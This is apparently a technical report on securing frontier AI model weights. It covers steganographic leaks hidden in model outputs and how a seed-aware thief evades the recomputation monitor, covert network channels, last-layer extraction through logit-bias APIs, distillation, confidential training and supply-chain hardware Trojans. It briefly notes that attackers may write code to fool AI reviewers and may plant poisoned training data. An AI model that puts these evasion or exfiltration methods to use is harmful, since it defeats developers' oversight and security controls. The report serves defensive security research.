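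In simulations on four open models, the monitor always caught a thief who didn't know the seed and hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, typically within 6 to 14 answers. A thief who knew the seed could stick to near-ties and was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token over 250 answers. At that rate, the service producing a million tokens per second would take about 17 years to leak 2 terabytes, or one year with compression, but a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens.

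Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested a simpler alarm that goes off at the first token Rinberg's method classifies as dangerous. It went off on almost all honest traffic and missed the thief who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had deliberately let each developer choose the rule for combining evidence, so this result counts against the simplest way to use their scores, not against recomputation itself.

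If the two runs matched exactly, a thief could not pass off altered outputs as rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues cite software released by the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2026 that makes inference repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. Designers could also make an inference-only chip add numbers in the same order every time. The checking server would still need its own copy of the weights, so it would need as much protection as the device it checks.

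### Timing, packet order and headers

A thief can hide data in the network traffic that carries an answer, as well as in the answer's words. Networks divide data into packets, and each packet has a header with fields such as port numbers and sequence numbers. A compromised server can choose some of these values freely, and can also vary when it sends packets and in what order.

Packet order alone can carry a lot of data. Suppose a service has 1,000 open connections and sends one packet on each every 10 milliseconds. It can send them in 1,000! orders, so each round can encode about 8,500 bits, or 850 kilobits per second. An accomplice who can watch the outgoing cable would receive almost as much data as a 1-megabit-per-second cap allows, even if every word of every answer passed the check.

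Cankaya and colleagues propose a secure gateway device to remove these channels. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world goes through it, and it processes each packet in three ways:

- It overwrites the free header fields with random values and sets unused bits to zero.
- It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, with the same number for each connection and always in the same order.
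- It computes a hash of the contents, so that an inspector can later check whether the operator's records match what was sent.

The gateway is designed to verify international agreements on AI, so neither the data centre's operator nor a foreign inspector should have to trust the other's hardware. The two sides generate the random values together. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. Optical splitters let both sides watch the result. A developer protecting its own weights could use a simpler version, since only the developer has to trust it.

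Some leaks would remain. A compromised server could fake a hardware failure and encode up to 13 bits in the point where the answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, so a thief who faked failures at that rate could send roughly 1,000 bits a day. That would be enough for a few encryption keys, but stealing a 2-terabyte model would take millions of years. Data hidden in the answers themselves is a far larger leak, and the gateway doesn't address it. The gateway also doesn't block signals sent by radio or through power lines.

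Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation at about 39 megabits per second, and they expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Other researchers have built devices that scrub packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Holding packets delays answers by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which a person reading a chatbot's reply would hardly notice.

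### Calculating the last layer

None of these checks would flag a customer who uses the service as the developer intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report recovering weights from OpenAI's models through the company's public interface.

The last step of a language model multiplies a vector by a table of weights to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of scores. Suppose the vector has two numbers and the vocabulary has five tokens. The table has two columns of five weights, and every list of scores is a weighted sum of those columns. After two suitable prompts, the scores for any third prompt are a weighted sum of the first two lists. An attacker can therefore find the vector's length by counting how many lists are independent. The same lists reveal the table, up to an unknown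 mixing of its columns.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) for only the five most likely tokens, but it let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five alongside a reference token, then read their log-probabilities and subtracted the bias. They repeated this until they had a score for every token.

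"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that extracted the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack was used to find only the length of the vector fed into that layer, at a cost of $200 and $800. The paper estimates that extracting the full layer would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the lengths.

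The last layer is a small part of a large model. With vectors of 10,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, it would have a billion weights, or 0.1% of a trillion-weight model. The researchers' blog summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says the method probably can't be extended to earlier layers, because the simple algebra it relies on doesn't work across the functions between them.

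The team notified the affected companies in December 2023. By March 2024, Google and OpenAI had restricted requests that combined the bias setting with log-probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models weren't vulnerable to it.

Later research found other ways to get similar information:

- OpenAI's interface still let a patient user work out any token's log-probability in 2025, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, explain. The user raises a token's bias until the model just selects it, and compares that bias with the log-probability of the original favourite.
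- Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, used 20 log-probabilities from a single request to identify the number format in which a model computes its scores. GPT-4 used 32-bit numbers and GPT-4o used a 16-bit format.
- Even the order of the tokens, without any probabilities, reveals an approximate last layer. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026), in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, demonstrated this on a model with 70 million weights.

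The result on rankings undermines one of the defences Carlini and colleagues suggested, replacing the bias setting with a list of forbidden tokens. Finlayson and colleagues point out that a user can recover the whole ranking by repeatedly asking for the next token and then forbidding it.

### Learning from the answers

Distillation needs none of these details, because it uses the model's answers as training data. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems with solutions written by R1. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, scored 47%.

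DeepSeek was copying its own model, but companies also copy other companies' models without permission. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models.

Hardware seals and non-interference proofs can't prevent distillation, because it uses only outputs the device is meant to release. An egress limit doesn't help much either, since distilling a model takes far less data than copying its weights. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 32 gigabytes, or 1.6% of the size of a 2-terabyte model. That much data could leave through a 1-megabit-per-second cap in three days.

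Brown and colleagues write that a distilled model typically falls well short of the original, and the distiller also has to supply a base model and computing power. But a competitor may want only some of the original's abilities, such as programming, and can choose its prompts accordingly. It may then find buying the model's answers much easier than breaking into a data centre.

### Remedies at the interface

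The simplest remedy is to return less detail. If the interface returns only text and has no bias setting, the attack by Carlini and colleagues no longer works directly. An attacker can still estimate a probability by asking the same question many times, but measuring a 10% probability to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 90,000 samples. Finlayson and colleagues found that returning a ranking of only the top few hundred or few thousand tokens also hides the last layer well, depending on the model.

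These restrictions take useful features away from legitimate users. Developers use the bias setting to control a model's wording, and researchers use log-probabilities to measure its confidence. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models still expose log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens. Removing them does nothing to stop distillation from text.

**Hiding the reasoning** that many models write before they answer withholds some of the most useful training data for distillation. It also reduces how much data has to leave the device. If a model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token answer, hiding the reasoning cuts the output by 90%. Greenblatt suggested going further by having the model write several answers and sending out only the best. With the reasoning hidden, users could not check how the model reached its conclusion, and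 the device would have to store the reasoning for later turns of the conversation. The answers would still be useful for distillation, and no theorem limits how useful they would be.

A third option is to add noise. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly, as some methods for marking AI-written text do, so that an attacker can't find the length of the last vector. Carlini and colleagues suggest a related defense, adding artificial dimensions to make the vector look longer than it is. They warn that enough noise to stop their attack could make the model less useful. If the noise is new each time, an attacker can also reduce it by repeating a question and averaging the scores. Repeating it 10,000 times makes the noise a hundred times smaller.

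Differential privacy would turn noise into a guarantee. Applied to a whole model, it would require that for any two sets of weights *W* and *W′* and any answer *a*,

Pr[*a* | *W*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*a* | *W′*],

where a smaller ε means more privacy. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the real model answers a question correctly 90% of the time. A model with random weights would then have to give the same answer at least 81% of the time. No useful model could satisfy this for many different questions.

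A weaker version of differential privacy compares only sets of weights that differ in a single number. It would hide any one weight, but a thief wants them all. The guarantee also gets weaker with each answer, because the values of ε add up. After a million answers at 0.1 each, the total is 100,000, which is too high for the bound to give any meaningful protection. Developers normally use differential privacy in training, where it hides individual records in the data and leaves the model useful.

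PAC privacy, which Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas of MIT introduced in 2023, has a more achievable goal. The designer limits how many bits of information the outputs carry about a secret, then uses that limit to calculate an attacker's best chance of reconstructing it. To decide how much noise to add, the designer draws many possible secrets at random and measures how much the outputs vary. For a frontier model, each draw could mean paying for another full training run. The guarantee would also cover only reconstruction of the weights, not imitation of the model. An egress limit of 32 gigabytes already prevents the answers from containing an exact copy of 2 terabytes of incompressible weights, but 32 gigabytes of answers may be plenty for distillation.

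Monitoring requests leaves the answers unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers have often evaded systems designed to detect model stealing. Limits on each account are also weak against someone with many accounts. 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 per account, which a busy customer could easily send. The developer therefore has to compare requests across accounts, which reduces customers' privacy and conflicts with some services' promises not to read prompts. A module on a customer's premises receives only its own requests, so it can't detect similar requests sent to other modules.

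### Why signatures have better proofs

Security proofs for digital signatures use a test in which the attacker collects signatures on any messages they choose, then tries to produce a valid signature on a new one. In the equivalent test for a language model, the attacker would collect answers to any prompts they choose, then try to produce a good answer to a new one. But producing good answers to new prompts from old examples is what machine learning does. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies models whose scores follow a simple pattern that researchers have observed in real language models. It proves that an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate any such model by requesting its scores.

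That algorithm needs the scores as well as the text. Some models that fit the pattern are believed to be hard to learn without querying them this way, which is a theoretical reason to hide the scores. But real models may not be hard to learn from text, and DeepSeek's results suggest that their useful abilities often aren't.

Finlayson and colleagues come closer to a cryptographic result. They prove that constructing a last layer that produces a given set of token rankings is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient solution. However, a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy in typical cases, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown theirs to be cryptographically secure. The result could help a developer identify a model, for example by showing that leaked weights are genuine, but it would not stop a competitor from copying the model's abilities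 by training on its answers.

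## Training, fine-tuning and research on sealed weights

Most of the proposed devices protect weights only during inference, which leaves the weights unchanged and repeats the same few operations. They offer no protection during the months of training before a frontier model is deployed, when researchers keep rewriting the training code.

Gekker and colleagues write that work on confidential computing has concentrated on inference, although training involves equally sensitive material, including private data sets, new architectures and intermediate copies of the weights. They call for designs that cover fine-tuning and pre-training, the long first stage of training. Their own weight module supports neither, because its store can be written only once. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) presents a confidential system for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but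 its benchmarks measure inference on a single Nvidia H200.

### One training step

A training run often consists of millions of steps (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). Each step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token, and a loss function scores its errors. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers and computes a gradient for each weight, which shows how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The chips then pool their gradients, and a program called the optimizer adjusts every weight. Periodically, the system saves a checkpoint, a copy from which it can resume after a failure.

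| Stage | What the chip reads | What it overwrites | What leaves the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Weights, training text | Intermediate values | Intermediate values, often weights |
| Backward pass | Weights, intermediate values | Gradients | Intermediate values, often weights |
| Gradient exchange | Gradients | Gradients | Gradients |
| Optimizer update | Gradients, weights, optimizer state | Weights, optimizer state | Often nothing |
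| Checkpoint | Weights, optimizer state | Nothing | A full copy of both |

In one common method, each GPU stores only a share of the weights and collects the rest from the other GPUs as needed, so weights often leave the chip.

The optimizer state takes up most of the memory. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight *w*: *m* for the gradient *g* and *v* for its square. In simplified form, with typical settings and a learning rate η, each step computes

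*m* ← 0.9*m* + 0.1*g*

*v* ← 0.95*v* + 0.05*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / √*v*.

In a common setup, training takes 16 bytes of memory per weight: 2 for a working copy of the weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 4 for each of the optimizer's two running averages. A trillion-weight model needs 16 terabytes, which would fill the HBM of 56 Rubin GPUs before counting any intermediate values. For inference at one byte per weight, the same model needs 1 terabyte and four GPUs. Some developers use smaller number formats in training, which reduces the total.

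All 16 bytes change at every step, so a write-once store won't work. The chip needs a path from its arithmetic circuits back into the weight memory, and must run a program that can both read and write that memory. Memory encryption also needs a small change. The version number that the whole model shares could rise by one at each step, as long as the chip rewrites every block exactly once per step.

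Gradients need as much protection as the weights. The Adam optimizer computes each update using only the gradients and a few settings, so an eavesdropper who knows the starting weights and sees every pooled gradient can repeat the updates and reconstruct the finished model. When a company fine-tunes a published model, the starting weights are public. In pre-training, a program generates them randomly from a seed, which an insider might know.

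### What confidential training costs

GPUs often pool gradients in a ring. Each GPU splits its gradients into chunks and passes them to its neighbour, which adds its own. With *n* GPUs, adding up the chunks takes *n* − 1 rounds, and distributing the totals takes another *n* − 1. If the links are encrypted, each GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another in every round, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) of these operations per exchange (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*). Training GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights, takes 142 exchanges per step. On four GPUs, each GPU therefore performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 encryption and decryption operations per step.

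Nvidia had not released drivers for this kind of training, so Lee and colleagues emulated the encryption with their own code. On four GPUs, encryption made a training step take 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches reduced the GPT-2 XL slowdown to 3.03 times. These results probably overstate the slowdown on current hardware, because Blackwell has dedicated circuits for encrypting links. GPT-2 XL also processed only one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to run alongside the encryption.

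Verma and Drean have since measured training with Nvidia's own confidential mode, as have Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

| Hardware | Training job | Extra time for the same work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B200 | 41 billion weights, 16-bit numbers | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B200 | 41 billion weights, 8-bit numbers | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
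| 8 B200 | Mixture of experts, 43 billion weights | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, adapters only | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, adapters only | 48% | Verma and Drean |

Verma and Drean reported throughput losses of 18% to 32.3%. A 32.3% loss means the same work takes 48% longer. They ran each job only once with protection and once without. Both pairs of researchers work for confidential computing companies (Tinfoil and Confidential.ai). The 8-bit result may also reflect poorly tuned software. Lower-precision numbers should make training faster, but even without protection the 8-bit job took 14.5 seconds per step, compared with 13.95 for the 16-bit job.

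Confidential mode slows adapter-only training more than full training, because training adapters takes less computation but the host still sends many of the same commands. On a B300, issuing one command took 26 microseconds in confidential mode and 7.4 without it.

Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown in confidential mode to encrypted traffic between GPUs and regard it as a hardware limit. But Verma and Drean found that confidential mode added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between B300s, and 9 to 13 between H200s, whose links are not encrypted. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from setting up each exchange, which Nvidia might be able to speed up in firmware.

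All these tests used a single server, whereas frontier pre-training uses thousands of GPUs in many servers. According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode blocks the direct route between a GPU's memory and the network card, so data has to pass through the processors at both ends. They measured about 10 gigabytes per second between a processor and one GPU. At that rate, 10 gigabytes of gradients would take at least a second to leave the GPU, compared with 0.2 seconds over a direct 400-gigabit connection. A new standard, TDISP, would let the GPU and the network card join the trusted environment directly, but their system didn't yet support it. Neither pair measured training across servers or on a 72-GPU Rubin rack. Since nobody has built a secure weight module, there are no results for training inside one.

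### What a training interface could offer

A sealed training device could accept whole jobs instead of individual commands. Each job would specify an approved program, a data set and settings such as the learning rate. The device would check the program's signature, run the program and release only encrypted checkpoints that other approved devices can open and a short list of statistics, such as the loss and the training speed.

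Releasing a few training statistics is harmless. One 32-bit loss value every ten seconds is 3.2 bits per second, and a thief who hid weights in it would need about 158,000 years to copy a 2-terabyte model. But engineers watching a large run may want several values for each layer and each expert. At ten thousand values every ten seconds, copying the model would take about 16 years, or one year if the thief first compressed the weights 16-fold.

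Code that users write themselves is much more dangerous. RAND warned about custom loss functions that output the weights one at a time, and adapters could leak them faster. If customers can write their own fine-tuning code and download the adapter it produces, a malicious program could fill the adapter with the base model's weights instead of trained values. If the adapter is 1% of the model's size, 100 jobs would be enough to copy the whole model, and each download would look like an ordinary file of numbers.

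Returning gradients can have the same result. Take a single weight *w*, an input *x* and the loss *L* = ½(*wx*)². The gradient is

d*L*/d*w* = *wx*²,

so a user who sets *x* to 1 gets back the weight itself. Users of a real language model would have less control, because they supply tokens and the device can fix the loss function.

A safer device would offer a few fixed training programs and keep adapters encrypted, so that customers could use the adapters only through the sealed hardware. It would also have to approve the training step as a whole, because a host can misuse individually approved operations by combining them. This works fairly well for pre-training, which repeats the same step for weeks, although engineers sometimes change a run in progress.

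The device must also give the keys only to the approved program. Many computing clusters use Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to servers, and Schambach and colleagues point out that its administrators can open a command line inside a running confidential virtual machine. EnclaveX therefore requires attestation of the training program as well as the virtual machine, so an administrator who gets into the machine still can't obtain the keys. This doesn't protect the weights if the approved program itself copies them.

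### Research as signed jobs

Researchers also study, test and convert weights after training. A signed job can replace direct access when they can specify the work in advance.

Evaluation is the easiest research to do on sealed weights. A signed program runs a fixed set of questions through the model and returns the scores, and many tests need only the ordinary inference interface. Researchers would lose some freedom to follow up a strange answer with a new test, especially one that needs token probabilities. Safety testers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a hidden ability, which would also require the training interface.

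Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits so that the model costs less to run, would also work well as a signed job. The program reads every weight and writes a smaller copy, which the device encrypts. The copy's size makes it easier to steal than the original. Engineers could no longer inspect the weights of a layer that converts badly and adjust them by hand, though error figures for each layer would help. If the module has a write-once store, the developer would have to quantize the weights before loading them.

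Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples also fits the job model, but new training methods would need a review before anyone could try them. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training rewards success, is harder to fit. A model that is learning to program has to run code it has just written, and nobody can sign that code in advance. The device could send the code to an isolated machine outside and receive a score. A cap of 1 megabit per second would let out about 5 billion tokens of code a day, which might be enough if the model's reasoning stayed inside the device.

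**Debugging** is affected more. Nvidia's confidential mode already turns off the tools that show how long each GPU operation takes, because those timings could leak protected data. Asad and Grunseid advise engineers to rely on measurements from the host and on overall speed. One of their early tests showed a 16% slowdown on a workload that actually slowed by 2%, because previous work had left the GPU in a bad state. A signed diagnostic could report the first layer that produced an invalid number, but only if someone had included that check in advance. Engineers could reproduce many bugs on a small model outside the device, but faults that appear only at full scale would take much longer to find.

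Interpretability research is the worst fit for sealed weights because researchers read the vectors inside the model, change some of them and decide what to try next from what they see. Returning those vectors would let an attacker calculate weights, so a signed job could return only conclusions, such as how accurately a simple classifier detects a concept in a given layer. Confidential mode also slows this work on today's GPUs. Verma and Drean note that interpretability tools can force the host to send each operation separately instead of replaying a recorded sequence. In their tests, running vLLM, a popular inference program, this way added 25 to 35 percentage points to the overhead. Researchers could explore on smaller or older models and submit only finished analyses to the sealed one, but they would miss anything that only the newest model does.

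### The draft standard's rules for code

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies similar restrictions to a whole laboratory. It bans interactive coding inside a Weight Enclave, and all code must pass testing and be signed before it runs there. Operations on protected weights need approval from two people, at least one of whom must hold the highest of the standard's five clearance levels.

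The air-gapped network outside the enclave has looser rules. Researchers can run code there that has not passed full human review, and can work with less sensitive models. AI-written experiments also run there, in confined machines with few privileges. A researcher could therefore test a new training method on a small model the same day, then submit it for use on the protected one. The delay would depend on the review, for which the draft sets no time limit. AI could speed up the review, although Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code to fool AI reviewers.

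Training data also has to pass a check, because an attacker can plant examples that give the model a hidden flaw. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and people examine what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Training across several sites

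Each Weight Enclave must fit within one facility. A company can have several, but may not connect them directly by network. Any data that exceeds the egress limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that staff carry between sites.

A cap of 1 megabit per second rules out training one model across sites in the usual way. At 2 bytes per weight, the gradients of a trillion-weight model take up 2 terabytes, and sending them once under the cap would take 185 days. A daily courier could carry them, but the usual method exchanges gradients at every step, and a run with ten-second steps completes 8,640 steps a day.

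Training methods that communicate less would help. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on separate groups of processors that exchanged updates only every 500 steps, and the results matched ordinary training. If each step took ten seconds, the groups would still exchange updates every 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with one exchange a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

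They leave open whether the rule is necessary. If encryption devices from different suppliers, installed one after another, could protect a long-distance link against a state, enclaves might be able to exchange gradients over a network. Otherwise, they write, the rule could "significantly constrain or preclude" training across sites. That would be a serious problem for a company whose largest training runs need more power than one site can supply.

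### Sealing only the finished model

A developer could avoid most of these problems by training in a guarded, isolated facility and putting only finished models into sealed devices, as RAND suggested. Pre-training produces almost nothing that has to leave the building until the end, so a very low limit on outgoing data barely interferes with it. Inference has to send out answers constantly, often from many sites, but its fixed operations suit sealed hardware. The developer could also start with an inference-only device instead of waiting for one that can train.

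The weights would still be readable on ordinary accelerators throughout training. A malicious engineer or compromised training code could copy them there, and the building's defences would have to stop the copy from getting out. A checkpoint stolen in the last week of a three-month run would probably be nearly as capable as the finished model, and a thief with enough computing power could complete the training.

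Sealing the deployed model doesn't protect the original and its checkpoints, which the developer will want to keep for research, fine-tuning and building the next version. The developer could encrypt the copies it isn't using and store them offline, but every new experiment would require loading one into readable memory. These measures therefore protect a model best when the developer rarely changes it after release. They help much less in the case that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues, a laboratory that uses its models mainly to improve their successors.

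## Loading weights, holding keys and updating the device

A developer that seals only its finished models still has to load them into the devices without giving anyone else a readable copy. Someone then has to hold the keys and install security fixes for as long as the devices run. A dishonest person at the factory, the cloud company or the developer could steal a model during these routine steps without attacking the enclosure.

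### The identity key

A secure weight module needs an identity key before it leaves the factory, so that a model's owner can later tell it from an imitation. In the simplest method, a factory machine generates the key and burns it into the chip's fuses. But whoever runs that machine could keep a copy of the key. They could then run a program that imitates the module on an ordinary computer and wait for an owner to send it weights.

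It is safer for the chip to generate the key pair itself and release only the public half. The chip can also derive the key from its hardware instead of storing it, as some enclosures do with their mesh. MIT's *This tiny chip can safeguard user data while enabling efficient computing* describes a machine-learning chip that derives its key from random manufacturing differences in its memory cells.

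With either method, the manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine module. Owners rely on that certificate, so a dishonest manufacturer could deceive them by creating a key pair on a laptop and certifying its public key, without any real module's private key. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's certificate-signing key could do the same.

### Altered and counterfeit parts

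Someone at the design company or the factory could also add a malicious circuit, known as a hardware Trojan. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates one for small devices that have both an AI accelerator and Wi-Fi. The circuit reads weights from on-chip memory and hides them in the short signal that opens each Wi-Fi transmission. It slightly weakens one of the signal's frequencies to send a 1 and leaves that frequency unchanged to send a 0. Eight frequencies carry one byte per transmission. The device keeps working normally while an accomplice within Wi-Fi range, roughly 30 to 50 metres indoors, collects the bytes.

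Barbaza and colleagues tested this on a pair of programmable radio boards. The Trojan increased the logic used on the sending board by about 1%. Over a stable, fast connection, it could leak the largest of their four small models within two hours. Some bits arrived wrong, but the thief could record the model several times and take a majority vote on each bit. The board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they supplied the weights from outside and demonstrated only the hidden radio channel, not a complete chip with a Trojan in it.

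The method would be far too slow to steal a frontier model's weights, since sending a terabyte at 3,000 transmissions a second would take more than ten years. Data-centre accelerators also don't have Wi-Fi. A Trojan in a secure weight module would be more useful for stealing the key to the weight file, because the same channel could send the 32-byte key in about a hundredth of a second. The thief would also need a copy of the encrypted file, which may be in ordinary cloud storage. Egress limits do little against this attack, so the developer has to guard the encrypted file as well.

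Attestation can catch a counterfeit accelerator that lacks a certified key, but a counterfeit voltage regulator or tamper sensor has no key to check. For hardware in general, the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues recommends lists of approved manufacturers and physical inspection, including X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. It also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry program, which private companies can use only when working under a government contract.

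X-rays can reveal an extra component on a circuit board but are much less likely to reveal a few hundred malicious transistors among tens of billions. They could also set off a sealed module's radiation sensors, so inspectors would have to do much of this inspection before the factory arms the enclosure.

Testing a sample doesn't solve the problem either. If ten modules in a delivery of 1,000 contain a Trojan and the developer takes 50 apart, there is about a 60% chance that all 50 are clean. If each module holds the whole model, a thief needs only one bad module to go into service.

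Publishing a chip's design makes it harder to hide a flaw in it, because outside engineers can search the design for mistakes and backdoors. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped to start, publishes the complete design of a root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, does the same for a root of trust that manufacturers can build into larger chips. Engineers still can't tell from the published files whether a factory built exactly that circuit, and the design of the accelerator around the root of trust usually remains secret.

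### Delivery and enrolment

A thief could swap a module in transit for one they have altered. The module's sensors, running on battery power, offer some protection on the journey. When the module arrives, the developer can have it sign a random number, then compare its public key with a list that the manufacturer sent separately.

The developer should then add the public key to its own list of enrolled modules and send weights only to those. This also limits what a dishonest manufacturer can do. The manufacturer could later forge a valid certificate for a key on a laptop, but that key wouldn't be on the developer's list. To get around the list, it would have to deliver a module whose private key it already knew.

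A dishonest employee could enrol a fake module, so the developer should require two people to approve each enrolment. Thiergart and colleagues already want two-person approval for operations on protected weights. They suggest enforcing this rule cryptographically, by splitting the required secret so that neither person can act alone.

### Sending weights past the host

The weights have to reach the module through a host that the owner may not trust. *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026) describes a design for an ASIC, a chip built for one kind of work, that exchanges keys directly with an outside party. The chip decrypts the model using secrets stored inside it and locks its memory so that the host can't read the decrypted weights. The owner then has to trust only the chip and its firmware.

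A direct exchange could work as follows:

1. The owner sends the module a fresh random number through the host.
2. The module creates a temporary key pair. It uses its identity key to sign the random number, a hash of its firmware and the temporary public key.
3. The owner checks that the module is enrolled and the firmware approved. The random number shows that the host isn't replaying an old answer.
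4. The owner creates a temporary key pair too and sends the module the public half, signed so that the host can't substitute its own.
5. Both sides calculate the same secret, and the owner uses it to encrypt the key to the weight file.

Step 5 uses a method called Diffie–Hellman. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. The module picks a private number, 6, and sends the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. The owner picks 15 and sends the remainder when 5¹⁵ is divided by 23, which is 19. The module then raises 19 to the power of 6, and the owner raises 8 to the power of 15. Both divide by 23 and get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret. The host sees only 5, 23, 8 and 19. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, the host has no practical way to calculate the secret from what it sees, but it can still block the messages.

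Few accelerators have been designed to work with a completely untrusted host. When Dhar and colleagues compared their Ascend-CC design with 13 earlier ones in 2024, they knew of only two that removed the host from the trusted computing base. One used a reprogrammable chip, and the other required large hardware changes to a Graphcore accelerator.

Today's commercial systems more often release the key to a TEE in the host's processor, which decrypts the weights before they reach the accelerator. The owner therefore has to trust the processor and the software in the confidential virtual machine as well as the accelerator. Physical attacks on server memory have already produced forged processor attestation reports.

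Genuine attestation reports can also be too coarse to tell programs apart. In Confidential AI's own product, two programs on the same machine produced the same attestation because the hardware had measured only the software present at start-up, as its *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. Without a further check, the key broker, which releases keys to approved software, could have given one program a key meant for another. A module that runs a single fixed program would avoid this problem.

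### Locks without a stored key

Researchers have also tried to make stolen weights useless on the wrong hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tested two approaches on small models.

A soft lock makes the model work badly on other chips. Some accelerators save time by skipping weights that are zero, so researchers trained models to work when one share of their weights is set to zero and fail at one other share. One image classifier with ten categories kept its 93% accuracy at the approved setting but fell to 10%, no better than guessing, at the other. A thief could undo some of these locks by retraining the model. Models locked in one configuration regained most of their accuracy after about five passes through the training data. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights was enough to recover much of it. A thief could also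 imitate the approved hardware in software, but this roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights.

A hard lock scrambles the weights with a key derived from the chip's behaviour. One version counted how many clock cycles a GPU took to repeat a series of additions. The count has at most 20 bits, so a thief could try all of its roughly one million possible values. Two different Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000, also gave the same count. Keys based on manufacturing differences are much stronger and can identify a single device. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes later designs that build this kind of device fingerprint into the circuits that store and multiply the weights, so the model runs correctly only on the matching chip.

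Clifford and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't have the approved hardware, and they say that none of their locks provides security on its own. A state trying to steal a frontier model can usually buy the approved type of GPU, so a lock tied to a type of chip would barely slow it down.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for deciding which machines may decrypt a model. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware evidence required to unlock them. OPAQUE designed it for AI developers whose customers insist on running models on their own infrastructure, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

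The model's builder and the custodian, who operates the key broker, both sign the policy. The broker checks attestation evidence from the server's processor and, if the policy requires it, from its GPU, then encrypts the model key for that server alone. The broker must also be configured in advance with which manifest to accept, because an attacker could write a lenient policy and sign it correctly with their own keys.

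A server's permission to run the model expires unless the server renews it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a server that misses a renewal must stop running the model and wipe its key. Enforcing this depends on a reliable clock. A customer who controls the clock could stop it and keep using an expired permission, so a secure weight module would need its own clock.

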